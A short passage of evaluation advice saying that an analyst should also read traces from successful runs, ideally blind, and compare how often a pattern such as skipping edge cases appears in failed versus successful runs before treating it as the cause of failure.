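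The analyst should also read some traces from successful runs, preferably without knowing which runs succeeded. If 30 of 50 failed traces skip the edge cases but 28 of 50 successful ones do too, skipping them probably doesn't explain the failures.
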